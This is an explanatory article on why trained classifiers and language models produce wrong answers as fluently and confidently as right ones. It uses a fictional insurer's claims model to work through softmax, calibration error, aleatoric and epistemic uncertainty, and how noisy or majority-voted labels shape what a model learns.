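# Why trained models give wrong answers as confidently as right ones

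## Fluency, confidence and correctness in a trained model

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote out. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer questions and decide applications. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones often read exactly like the right ones. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued that human mistakes tend to come with signs of ignorance. Someone who gets calculus wrong, for example, is also likely to answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus. They argued that a large language model, which learns to continue text by training on a great mass of it, is just as confident when it is completely wrong. This common complaint is partly right, but "confident" has several meanings, and a model can be unsure in one sense while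 its answer sounds certain in another.

In a fictional example, an insurer has twenty years of water-damage claims on file. Each file holds the customer's description, a few facts about the house, and a clerk's decision to pay or refuse. The clerks sometimes disagreed. One paid for a slow leak behind a kitchen wall, and another refused a nearly identical claim the same month. The insurer trains a model on the files, using each clerk's decision as the label, the answer that training treats as correct. The model then replaces the clerks. A clerk with a hard file could ask a colleague or write "not sure" on it. Whether the model's output shows similar uncertainty depends on how the model produces it.

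### From scores to one output

The simplest model for the job is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here "pay" and "refuse". The program turns the claim into numbers, and layers of arithmetic reduce these to one score per class. Scores can take any value, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the probability of class $k$ with score $z^{(k)}$ is

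$$\hat{p}^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z^{(k)})}{\sum_j \exp(z^{(j)})}$$

Suppose a model gives a claim a score of 0.4 for "pay" and 0 for "refuse". The exponentials are 1.49 and 1.00, their sum is 2.49, and the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. The last step, argmax, outputs the class with the largest probability, which is "pay".

Claims with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both come out as "pay", and the output doesn't show which was which. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used open-source machine learning library, separates estimating a probability from making a decision. Its *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares the two steps to asking how likely rain is and then asking whether to take an umbrella. The command `predict_proba` returns the probabilities, while `predict` returns only the class. scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*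 gives the default cut-off for `predict` as a probability of 0.5. If the insurer's programmers store only the result of `predict`, the database will hold decisions without probabilities, and nobody can later pick out the claims that stood at 0.51.

The insurer also needs a language model to write letters to its customers. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, using the same softmax. The software picks one token (the most likely one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "Damage from a slow leak is", the model might give "covered" a probability of 0.60 and "not" a probability of 0.35. Once the software has picked "covered", that word is part of the input for every later step, and the rest of the letter explains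 when the money will arrive. If the software had picked "not", the model would have produced an equally well-written refusal.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give an answer a probability of 0.36. This product is hard to interpret as confidence because it shrinks as the answer gets longer and because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, the probability of an approval is split between "We will pay" and "We have approved your claim". For free-form answers, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore samples five responses, groups those that mean the same thing and adds up the probabilities within each group.

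Few users see a model's token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability, along with a few of the most likely alternatives, but a programmer has to switch it on. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the same interface, notes that support for its settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), most deployed models do not expose token probabilities.

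### Pretraining and post-training

A language model first gets its probabilities from pretraining. The training procedure runs through an enormous body of text and, at each position, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculations, to make that token more probable. The penalty that drives the adjustment is log loss, which the next section works through. Nothing in the process marks a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Rotaru (2026), in *Neurograf v1*, built five small Romanian base models this way, each on the same 131 billion tokens.

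Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and often on human ratings. People give some responses a thumbs-up, and training makes similar responses more likely. Where software can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, the check can replace the human rating. Rotaru used only example conversations, 178,502 entries that a larger language model wrote on topics taken from Romanian web addresses. The set included some unanswerable requests, but factual verification was not the aim. Post-training can also make a model's confidence match its accuracy less closely, as discussed in a later section.

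### Four properties of one answer

Suppose a customer's policy gives her 30 days to report a burst pipe. She asks the insurer's assistant how soon she must report it, and it answers, "You must report the damage within 14 days. I am 95% certain of this."

The answer has perfect *fluency*, meaning that it is well formed and reads naturally, whether or not it is true. Its *model probability*, the probability the model assigned to that output, may have been quite low. For example, the model might have assigned 0.35 to "14" and 0.30 to "30", with the rest spread over other numbers. The answer's *stated confidence*, the certainty it expresses in words or as a percentage, is 95%. Its *correctness* depends on whether it matches the policy, and it does not.

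The model generates the 95% as a few more tokens, in the same way as the rest of the sentence, though people tend to take it for a measurement. No step copies the 0.35 into the text. Training may make the two numbers agree, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees it.

In the models that researchers have measured, stated confidence is only loosely related to the probability the model assigns to its answer. Zhang and colleagues had 30 openly available models answer classification questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, then compared the ratings with the probability of the chosen option. The correlation across questions averaged 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well the two measures separate right answers from wrong ones. Each was scored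 by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two multiple-choice tests, token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated percentages between 0.51 and 0.68.

The underlying probabilities therefore held some information about the errors that was mostly missing from the stated confidence figures. This weakens the claim that models are equally confident whether they are right or wrong, which describes the tone of many answers better than it describes the probabilities. But stated confidence is not always the worse guide to correctness. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that reach opposite conclusions about which signal is better, and shows that the result can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

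Testing the insurer's classifier against the clerks' decisions can also overstate its correctness. A clerk can misread a policy, and a model that reproduces the misreading is scored as correct.

### Why false answers read well

Almost every page of training text contains examples of grammar, but a particular fact, such as the reporting deadline in one insurer's 2019 policy, may appear on one page or none. According to OpenAI, errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear as models grow because both follow consistent patterns, whereas a pet's birthday follows no pattern and can't be predicted from other text.

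Rotaru's models, which ranged from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, show the two kinds of learning. On 100 grammar probes, Rotaru measured how far each model favoured the correct continuation over an incorrect one, as a difference in log probability. Even the smallest model developed a clear preference early in training and finished with a margin of 1.47. The two largest, at 3.2 and 6 billion parameters, finished almost level at 1.771 and 1.779. On 1,000 four-choice quiz questions, where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 35.9% for the smallest model to 65.0% for the largest, and it was still rising with size at the top of the range. The probes test simple contrasts, and these models are tiny next to a commercial assistant, so the percentages do not apply to one, but a commercial assistant probably also learns grammar long before facts.

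*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) helps explain why the errors are so plausible. A model learning about a population of individuals first learns how the values of each attribute are distributed overall, and only later, sometimes after a long plateau, learns which value belongs to whom. Between those points, the model would answer a question about someone's birthday with a correctly formatted date in a sensible range, but the date would nearly always be wrong.

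In a similar example from OpenAI, a widely used chatbot was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and gave three different dates, all wrong. The insurer's "14 days" is the same type of error, since reporting deadlines tend to be round numbers of days or weeks. Garbled text might still be a warning sign, but when nearly every answer is fluent, readers can't use fluency to tell true answers from false ones.

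### Calibration

A confidence of 90% in a single answer is hard to call right or wrong. Over many answers it becomes testable. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, about 70% are right. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The definition works for model probability and for stated confidence alike, so a claim that some model "is well calibrated" means little until one knows which of them the speaker has in mind.

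Suppose the insurer checks 100 answers that its model gave at 90% confidence and finds that 70 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. If the insurer had been accepting every answer above 85% confidence unchecked, the other 30 were confident errors, meaning wrong answers with high enough confidence to be accepted.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

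$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With only the 100 answers above, the ECE is 0.20. Adding 100 answers at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right and the gap is therefore zero, lowers the ECE to $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$, although the answers at 90% are as poorly calibrated as before. Guo and colleagues therefore also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which stays at 0.20 here. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured an average ECE of 0.191 for the stated confidence of base models.

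Because the formula takes absolute values, the ECE does not show whether a model's confidence is above its accuracy (overconfidence) or below it (underconfidence). In the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) treats overconfidence as worse because it gives a false sense of security. The number of groups also matters, since too few can hide differences and too many leave some groups with hardly any answers.

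Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer image classifier of 1990s design with a 110-layer one from 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. A calibrated model can still be useless for finding doubtful claims. If it assigns 0.7 confidence to every claim and gets 70% of them right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong claims.

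### Two meanings of 0.6

The model gave the earlier claim a probability of 0.60 for "pay". If the model is perfectly calibrated, clerks paid 60% of all the claims with this figure. Every claim in the group may be doubtful, because the policy is vague about slow leaks and any clerk would pay any of these claims with a probability of 0.6. Or none of them may be doubtful, because six in ten are plainly covered and four in ten are plainly excluded, but the insurer never gave the model the plumbers' reports that show which are which.

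Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it comes from randomness in the case itself and *epistemic* when it comes from missing knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty, but could resolve the uncertainty about the word by looking it up in a dictionary. They point out that a single probability distribution does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

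Calibration cannot distinguish ambiguous cases from clear ones that the model cannot tell apart. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows this with X-rays that a model gives a 50% chance of needing a cast. With one label per X-ray, both kinds of case produce the same data, but a second, independent opinion on each X-ray separates them. Suppose two clerks independently decide every claim that a model gives a 0.60 chance of being paid. If the uncertainty comes from a vague policy, one clerk pays and the other refuses in $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of claims. If it comes entirely from a report that the clerks have and the model lacks, they never disagree.

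Real claims will fall somewhere between, and the same idea measures where. Let $p$ be the chance that a clerk would pay a given claim, and $\bar{p}$ its average over the group. Then

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, which is 0.24 here. The term $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the uncertainty inherent in the claims themselves, and it equals half the rate at which two clerks disagree. $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the uncertainty due to differences between claims that the model misses. If the clerks disagree on 24% of claims, each part is 0.12. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per claim are enough to split the uncertainty this way for squared error.

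If the insurer's model has to decide on the spot, it will pay at 0.6 in either situation, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the source of the doubt makes no difference to forced decisions. The source matters when someone can postpone the decision or look for more information. A plumber's report can supply missing knowledge, but a vague clause needs a ruling from whoever wrote the policy. The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so the two labels have a clear meaning only within a given model of the situation.

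The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for a second clerk. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) tested 29 models, partly on pairs of sentences where people disagree about whether one contradicts the other. Measures of difficulty taken from the models tended to rise with human disagreement, but the relationship was weak and did not run consistently in one direction. A 0.6 from the classifier is therefore poor evidence that four clerks in ten would refuse the claim. To find out how often clerks disagree, the insurer would need to have a second clerk decide archived claims again.

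## How contradictory records become a learned rule

Each of the insurer's files holds one claim and one decision, so the clerks' disagreement appears only across files, as similar claims with different decisions. Log loss, the penalty used to train most classifiers and language models, largely determines what a model learns from those files.

### Log loss and past frequencies

Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. The loss is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, 0.693 when it is 0.5, and 2.303 when it is 0.1.

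Suppose the files contain 10,000 claims that look identical to the model, and the clerks paid 6,000 of them. The model has to give all of these claims the same probability $q$ of "pay", and its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, which equals zero only at $q = 0.6$. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its lowest point, with a loss of about 0.673. A probability of 0.5 would give 0.693, 0.9 would give 0.984, and 0.99 would give 1.848. Log loss therefore penalises any probability more extreme than the records support, so it doesn't push a model towards overconfidence here.

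The individual training steps lead to the same result. Each paid claim pushes the model's score for "pay" up in proportion to $1-q$, and each refused claim pushes it down in proportion to $q$. When $q = 0.6$, the upward pushes add up to 6,000 × 0.4 = 2,400 and the downward ones to 4,000 × 0.6 = 2,400, so they cancel. The pushes also balance in this way for any other frequency and any number of possible answers, including the possible next tokens in a language model.

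The next step removes this doubt. With the default cut-off of 0.5, the system outputs "pay" every time, so the insurer now pays all 10,000 claims, where its clerks paid 6,000. This is the best the system can do by the usual measure, which is how often it agrees with the records. Always paying agrees with 60% of them, while paying a random 60% of claims would agree with only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$. A language model that draws its tokens at random would, in a sense, preserve the split. About six letters in ten would approve the claim and four would refuse it, all in the same assured tone.

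### A clue that separates the offices

No model can remove the remaining loss of 0.673 using only the facts it has, but one more fact may remove most of it. Suppose a northern office decided 6,000 of the claims and paid 98% of them, while a southern office decided the other 4,000 and paid 3%. The total is still 6,000 payments. If the files include the customer's postcode, the loss is lowest when the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.98 in the north and 0.03 in the south, and the average loss drops to 0.113.

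A clerk who read files from both offices would notice that they interpret the policy differently, and could ask which interpretation is right. The model instead learns a nearly certain rule for each office, so its probabilities no longer show the conflict. Log loss also doesn't distinguish good reasons from accidental ones. A postcode might matter because one district floods more often, or only because it shows which office handled the claim, but it lowers the loss equally in both cases.

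If head office now ruled on whether the policy covers these leaks, the same ruling would apply to all 10,000 claims. The two models would then compare as follows.

| | Without postcode | With postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss on the records | 0.673 | 0.113 |
| Decisions that agree with the records | 60% | 97.6% |
| Correct decisions if the policy covers the leaks | 100% | 60% |
| Correct decisions if the policy excludes them | 0% | 40% |

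The postcode makes the model much better at matching the records. This improvement is the same whether the policy covers the leaks or excludes them, so it can't be used to tell which ruling is right. If the policy covers them, the postcode makes the model much worse at applying the policy, and it refuses 4,000 valid claims at 97% confidence. If the policy excludes them, the postcode makes the model better at applying the policy, although it still pays 6,000 invalid claims at 98% confidence.

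### Calibrated to the records, wrong about the policy

The model with the postcode has an expected calibration error of zero when measured against the records. For example, the clerks refused 97% of the southern claims that it refuses at 97% confidence. If we instead measure it against a policy that covers the leaks, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.02 in the north and 0.97 in the south, so the error is $0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.97 = 0.40$.

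Programmers normally test a model on files they kept out of training. Here those files come from the same two offices and contain the same split, so a larger test set only measures the model's agreement with the clerks more precisely. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes a model's *risk*, which is its rate of error against the truth, from its *disagreement rate*, which is its rate of mismatch with examples that may themselves be wrong. The insurer can measure only the disagreement rate with these files.

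Better statistics cannot close this gap, because two different policies could produce the same files. The policy might cover the leaks, with the southern office wrong 97% of the time, or exclude them, with the northern office wrong 98% of the time. The data are identical in either case, so any given training method would return the same model. Diochnos presents a theorem by Kearns and Li that uses this kind of argument. An adversary who can replace about 9% of the training examples can make two different rules generate exactly the same data, so no method can guarantee an error rate below 10%, however many examples it gets. A misreading shared by clerks has a similar effect, even though they are not adversaries.

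A second opinion, which revealed disagreement in the previous section, may also fail here, because two southern clerks deciding independently would disagree on only $2 \times 0.97 \times 0.03 \approx 6\%$ of these claims. To find the error, the insurer needs answers from outside the process that created the records, such as a sample of claims that head office decides afresh from the policy.

Faulty labels can also make a good model look bad. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse annotators who say "yes" to a fraction $a$ of the cases whose true answer is no and a fraction $b$ of those whose true answer is yes. If the true rate of yes in a group of cases is $m$, the labels show a rate of

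$$a + (b-a)\,m$$

Reviewers might approve 10% of the claims they should refuse and 70% of those they should pay. Of the claims that a perfectly calibrated model gives a 0.8 probability of being payable, they would then approve a fraction $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58$. Judged by their labels, the model appears overconfident by 22 points, and adjusting it to fit them would make its calibration worse. Hanada and Futami find that collecting more test data, averaging the labels or taking a majority vote does not in general remove this bias.

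Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can reverse the formula and recover the 0.8. Estimating them without true answers requires several annotators per case, and the method assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the true answer. Clerks who learned the same misreading from the same manager violate that assumption. *LWCal* (2026) uses a simpler remedy, giving less weight to labels that differ from the model's predictions. That may catch stray errors, but it would not reduce the weight of the southern office's labels, because the model's predictions match them.

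Real records can also be misleading. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes an algorithm that US health care programmes used to decide whom to enrol. It used past health care costs to estimate medical need. Because more money is spent on white patients on average, the algorithm gave them higher scores than Black patients with the same health profile. Checking such a system against more cost records would not reveal the problem.

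### Random errors do less harm

The two offices are a hard case because if either is wrong, it makes the same mistake nearly every time. Random mistakes are far easier to learn from. Suppose the policy covers the leaks and every clerk wrongly refuses 40% of claims at random. The records again show 6,000 payments, but no postcode predicts the refusals, so the model correctly pays every claim.

Diochnos gives the general result, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988. If each label has the same chance $\eta$ of being flipped, with $\eta$ below one half, a rule whose true error rate is $R$ will disagree with the records at a rate of

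$$\eta + R\,(1-2\eta)$$

With 20% of labels flipped, a rule with a true error rate of 5% disagrees with 23% of the records, and one with a true error rate of 15% disagrees with 29%. The better rule still disagrees with fewer records, but identifying it takes more data. The number of examples in the standard guarantee grows with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is about 2.8 at 20% errors and 25 at 40%. A more realistic version lets the label error rate vary from case to case but requires it to stay below one half everywhere, and in the southern office it may be 97%.

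When there are many possible answers, random errors are spread across them, so each wrong answer is rare. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes and half its training labels are wrong, with each wrong label picked at random from the other classes. The best model gives the right class a probability of 0.5 and every other class about 0.0005, so the right class is still by far the most likely. If the wrong labels were all the same class, that class and the right one would each get 0.5.

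Experiments are consistent with this when there is enough data. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained image classifiers on correct labels plus an equal number of random wrong ones. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, accuracy went from 73.8% without the wrong labels to 74.8% with them. They attribute the small gain to the extra computation that their design gave the noisy runs. On smaller datasets, accuracy fell, from 64.5% to 45.9% on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes and from 78.96% to 61.65% on CIFAR-100.

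Peng and Jin also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on text with half of the target tokens replaced at random. Its log loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The frequency argument explains nearly all of this increase, because when half the tokens are random, the best possible model gives each real token about half the probability it otherwise would, which adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. Random errors in the records thus tend to lower the model's probabilities, whereas the systematic errors of the southern office produced a high probability for the wrong answer.

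### Memorised labels

The derivation of 0.6 assumed that the model could not tell the 10,000 claims apart. Real files differ in their dates, amounts and wording, and a large enough network can use those details to learn each clerk's decision separately. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels in an image collection with random ones, and a network still reached 100% accuracy on its training images. On new images it scored 9.78%, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. On ImageNet, a network learned the random labels of a million images with 95.2% accuracy.

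A network that has memorised its files gives each disputed claim a probability close to 0 or 1, depending on which clerk happened to decide it, rather than the 0.6 it gave before. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from a different random starting point. As the networks memorised the labels, their predictions on unseen images became more confident and differed more from one network to the next, while accuracy stayed near chance. Comparing several separately trained copies of a model can therefore expose memorised noise, but it would probably not expose the postcode rule, since every copy would learn it.

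Later work has shown that networks don't memorise wrong labels immediately or completely. According to *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), correct labels dominate the early part of training and networks may overfit the wrong ones later, which is a reason to stop training early. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) repeated the random-label experiment with data augmentation, a common practice in which networks train on altered copies of each image. The networks fitted the random labels only in their last layers, and the earlier layers still learned useful features of the images. Together with the ImageNet result, this suggests that large and varied data protects a network against scattered errors, though none of this protects against a consistent error.

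### Right and wrong solutions in one training text

A language model's training data may contain a right answer to a question in one document and a wrong answer to it in another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reproduced this on a small scale, with a main training text of 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once with an error. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in another the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type followed the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab + c$. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each version and measured how much probability they gave to the correct solution.

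The usual test compares the correct solution with one wrong solution and counts how often the correct one gets the higher probability. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each wrong one, and so wins every comparison without favouring correctness at all. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could produce. If the correct solution has probability $c$ and the $n$ possible wrong ones have probabilities $w_1$ to $w_n$, the correct solution's share is

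$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Since correct and wrong solutions were equally common, a model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take.

Against random errors, the correct solution had a share of 59.0% on the main set of problems in the largest main model (86 million parameters). On a second set, the share was 59.4%. The usual comparison greatly exaggerates the effect, with the correct solution winning 87.4% of the time on the main set. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on that set, though the measure reads too low for very small models. On the second set, models already preferred correct solutions at 12 million parameters.

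When the false rules were consistent, models of every size showed no preference for the true solutions. At 86 million parameters, they favoured the true solution in 48.8% of pairs. The small shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, which raises their probability. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, the models favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs at a ratio of 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20. A test on Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, such as "Japan" for every "France", also found no preference for the originals.

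A model's top answer can be right more often than the share of correct records suggests, because random errors spread the remaining probability over many different wrong answers. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their most likely solution, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained with the consistent rule solved 35.5%.

A further experiment varied how predictable the wrong answers were. Each wrong answer was the true product plus a number from a fixed ten-entry table. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which entry to use, so a model could learn the pattern. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 43.4% in this version, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. This difference held up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only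 with the wrong answer that the pattern picked. The low share may therefore reflect less certainty about the correct answer rather than a shift to the false system, but Krestnikov's saved results are not enough to tell which.

Krestnikov originally had a more ambitious explanation, based on the fact that training to predict text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. Models might favour truth because a single true system takes less space to describe than a mass of unrelated errors. The paper keeps compression only as a possible interpretation, and withdraws the claim that preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system. Two experiments had seemed to support the original explanation. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the usual comparison score from 47% to 79%, but the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the other, false rules that needed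 more stored numbers appeared easier to reject, but the trend vanished when Krestnikov counted all the possible wrong answers.

In one exception to the general pattern, a consistent false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution prevailed, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Consistent errors therefore do not always survive training, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. The main contrast is still what one would expect from the frequency argument, except for the modest extra preference for correct answers over random errors.

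### Two facts about one person

Conflicting facts have a similar effect. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that contradicted the first on one point. Niels Cavalli, for example, attended the University of Ukopnwm in one text and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They then trained four existing language models further on these texts and had each model complete sentences about the disputed facts.

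In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, the two conflicting answers had average probabilities of 0.434 and 0.414. When the researchers trained the model without the contradictory biographies, the remaining answer had a probability of 0.662. The other three models also split their probability almost evenly, giving each answer between 0.34 and 0.40. A user would not see this split, only a sentence naming one university.

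The university the user sees can depend on how the prompt is worded. Pham and colleagues tried five wordings for each disputed fact. In GPT-2 XL, each of the two answers came first for at least one wording in 48.6% of cases, compared with 65% to 69% in the other models. Someone who asked only once would have no reason to suspect a second answer. The researchers planted these conflicts late, by training repeatedly on a small set of texts, so conflicts that models pick up from ordinary web text may be less evenly balanced.

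### The question put to the annotators

Consistent, careful labels can still teach a model the wrong rule if the annotators were answering a different question from the one the model will decide. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

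One group of annotators saw only the features, not the code prohibiting them, and marked which were present in an image or text. The researchers then counted any item with a prohibited feature as a violation. Another group read the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same result. Each method collected 20 judgements on each of 2,000 items per code.

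People were more likely to report a prohibited feature than to say that an item with that feature broke the rule. The proportion of "violation" labels differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and forum comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. For the meal policy, the two methods gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of items. Telling the people who reported features what the judgement was about, for instance whether clothes would suit an office or school, did not remove the difference.

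The researchers suggest that people may see a wrong verdict as worse than a wrong description, because the first can harm someone while the second only misstates a fact. Annotators may therefore give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

Models trained on the two sets of labels reproduced the difference between them. Those trained on descriptions were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements, and they wrongly reported violations more often. Training on descriptions reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. Testing such a model on more descriptions would not reveal the problem, just as testing on more southern claims does not reveal a misread policy.

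The annotators were online workers applying made-up rules, so the gap may be larger or smaller for trained claims staff. Balagopalan and colleagues also leave open whether people judge better by establishing the facts first or by reaching a verdict and then justifying it. If the insurer's staff tick a box for "gradual damage" and its software refuses every ticked claim, the software may well refuse claims that the same staff would have paid.

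## How human workers' doubts drop out of the training data

An insurance clerk who ticks "gradual damage" on a claim may have hesitated for ten minutes, but the file shows only the tick. If asked, the clerk could say how sure they were, which clause was unclear, which document was missing, whom they consulted, and that a colleague decides such claims the other way. The insurer uses a table of past decisions as training data, and that table usually has no columns for any of this.

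Some of the facts behind a decision never reach the log either. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) points out that people often use information that is hard to record. A doctor can see how ill a patient looks. Staff who screen reports of child maltreatment can phone other people who know the case, while a model can only recommend investigating or not, using the information it already has. If a claims clerk phones the plumber and then pays the claim, the log records the payment but not the call. The model learns that claims with similar files get paid, even though the clerk paid this one because of a fact that was never in the file.

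### One claim in the log

Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a slow leak behind a kitchen wall. To get a more reliable label, the insurer has five clerks decide the claim separately, on a form that offers only "pay" and "refuse".

| Clerk's estimate that the policy covers the leak | What the clerk could have reported | What the form records |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Paid a similar claim last month | Pay |
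| 60% | The plumber's report is missing | Pay |
| 55% | The clause on gradual damage is unclear | Pay |
| 45% | Asked a supervisor, who was unsure too | Refuse |
| 20% | Clerks in the other office pay these | Refuse |

On average, the five clerks put the chance that the policy covered the claim at 54%. The form records their answers as three votes to two for paying, or 60%, and a majority vote reduces these to the single label "pay". The claim therefore gets the same label as a burst pipe claim that all five clerks would have paid immediately.

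The same thing happens with medical images. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) shows two photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for damage caused by diabetes. Every doctor gave the first photograph a 1, while the grades for the second varied widely. Doctors later discussed the photographs and settled on a final grade of 1 for both.

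Majority voting also changes the frequencies that a model learns. If each clerk has a 60% chance of paying any claim in a group of similar claims, single decisions produce 60% "pay" labels. A majority vote of five clerks produces 68%, and a majority vote of 25 produces 85%. Adding voters therefore makes the model more confident about these claims, even though the clerks are as divided as before.

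Majority voting removes careless mistakes. If the policy plainly covers a leak and each clerk presses the wrong key 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. But the vote also removes real doubts. Storing the vote count next to the label would cost almost nothing and would preserve the difference between a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote.

### Disagreement as a warning

When two clerks decide the same case differently, they can reveal that it is doubtful even if neither reports any doubt. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* describes a customer who accidentally sent the same application to two offices of a global financial services firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. The difference also exposed a problem with how the two offices applied their shared guidelines. If one model had priced both applications, the quotes would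 have matched, whether they were right or wrong, and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

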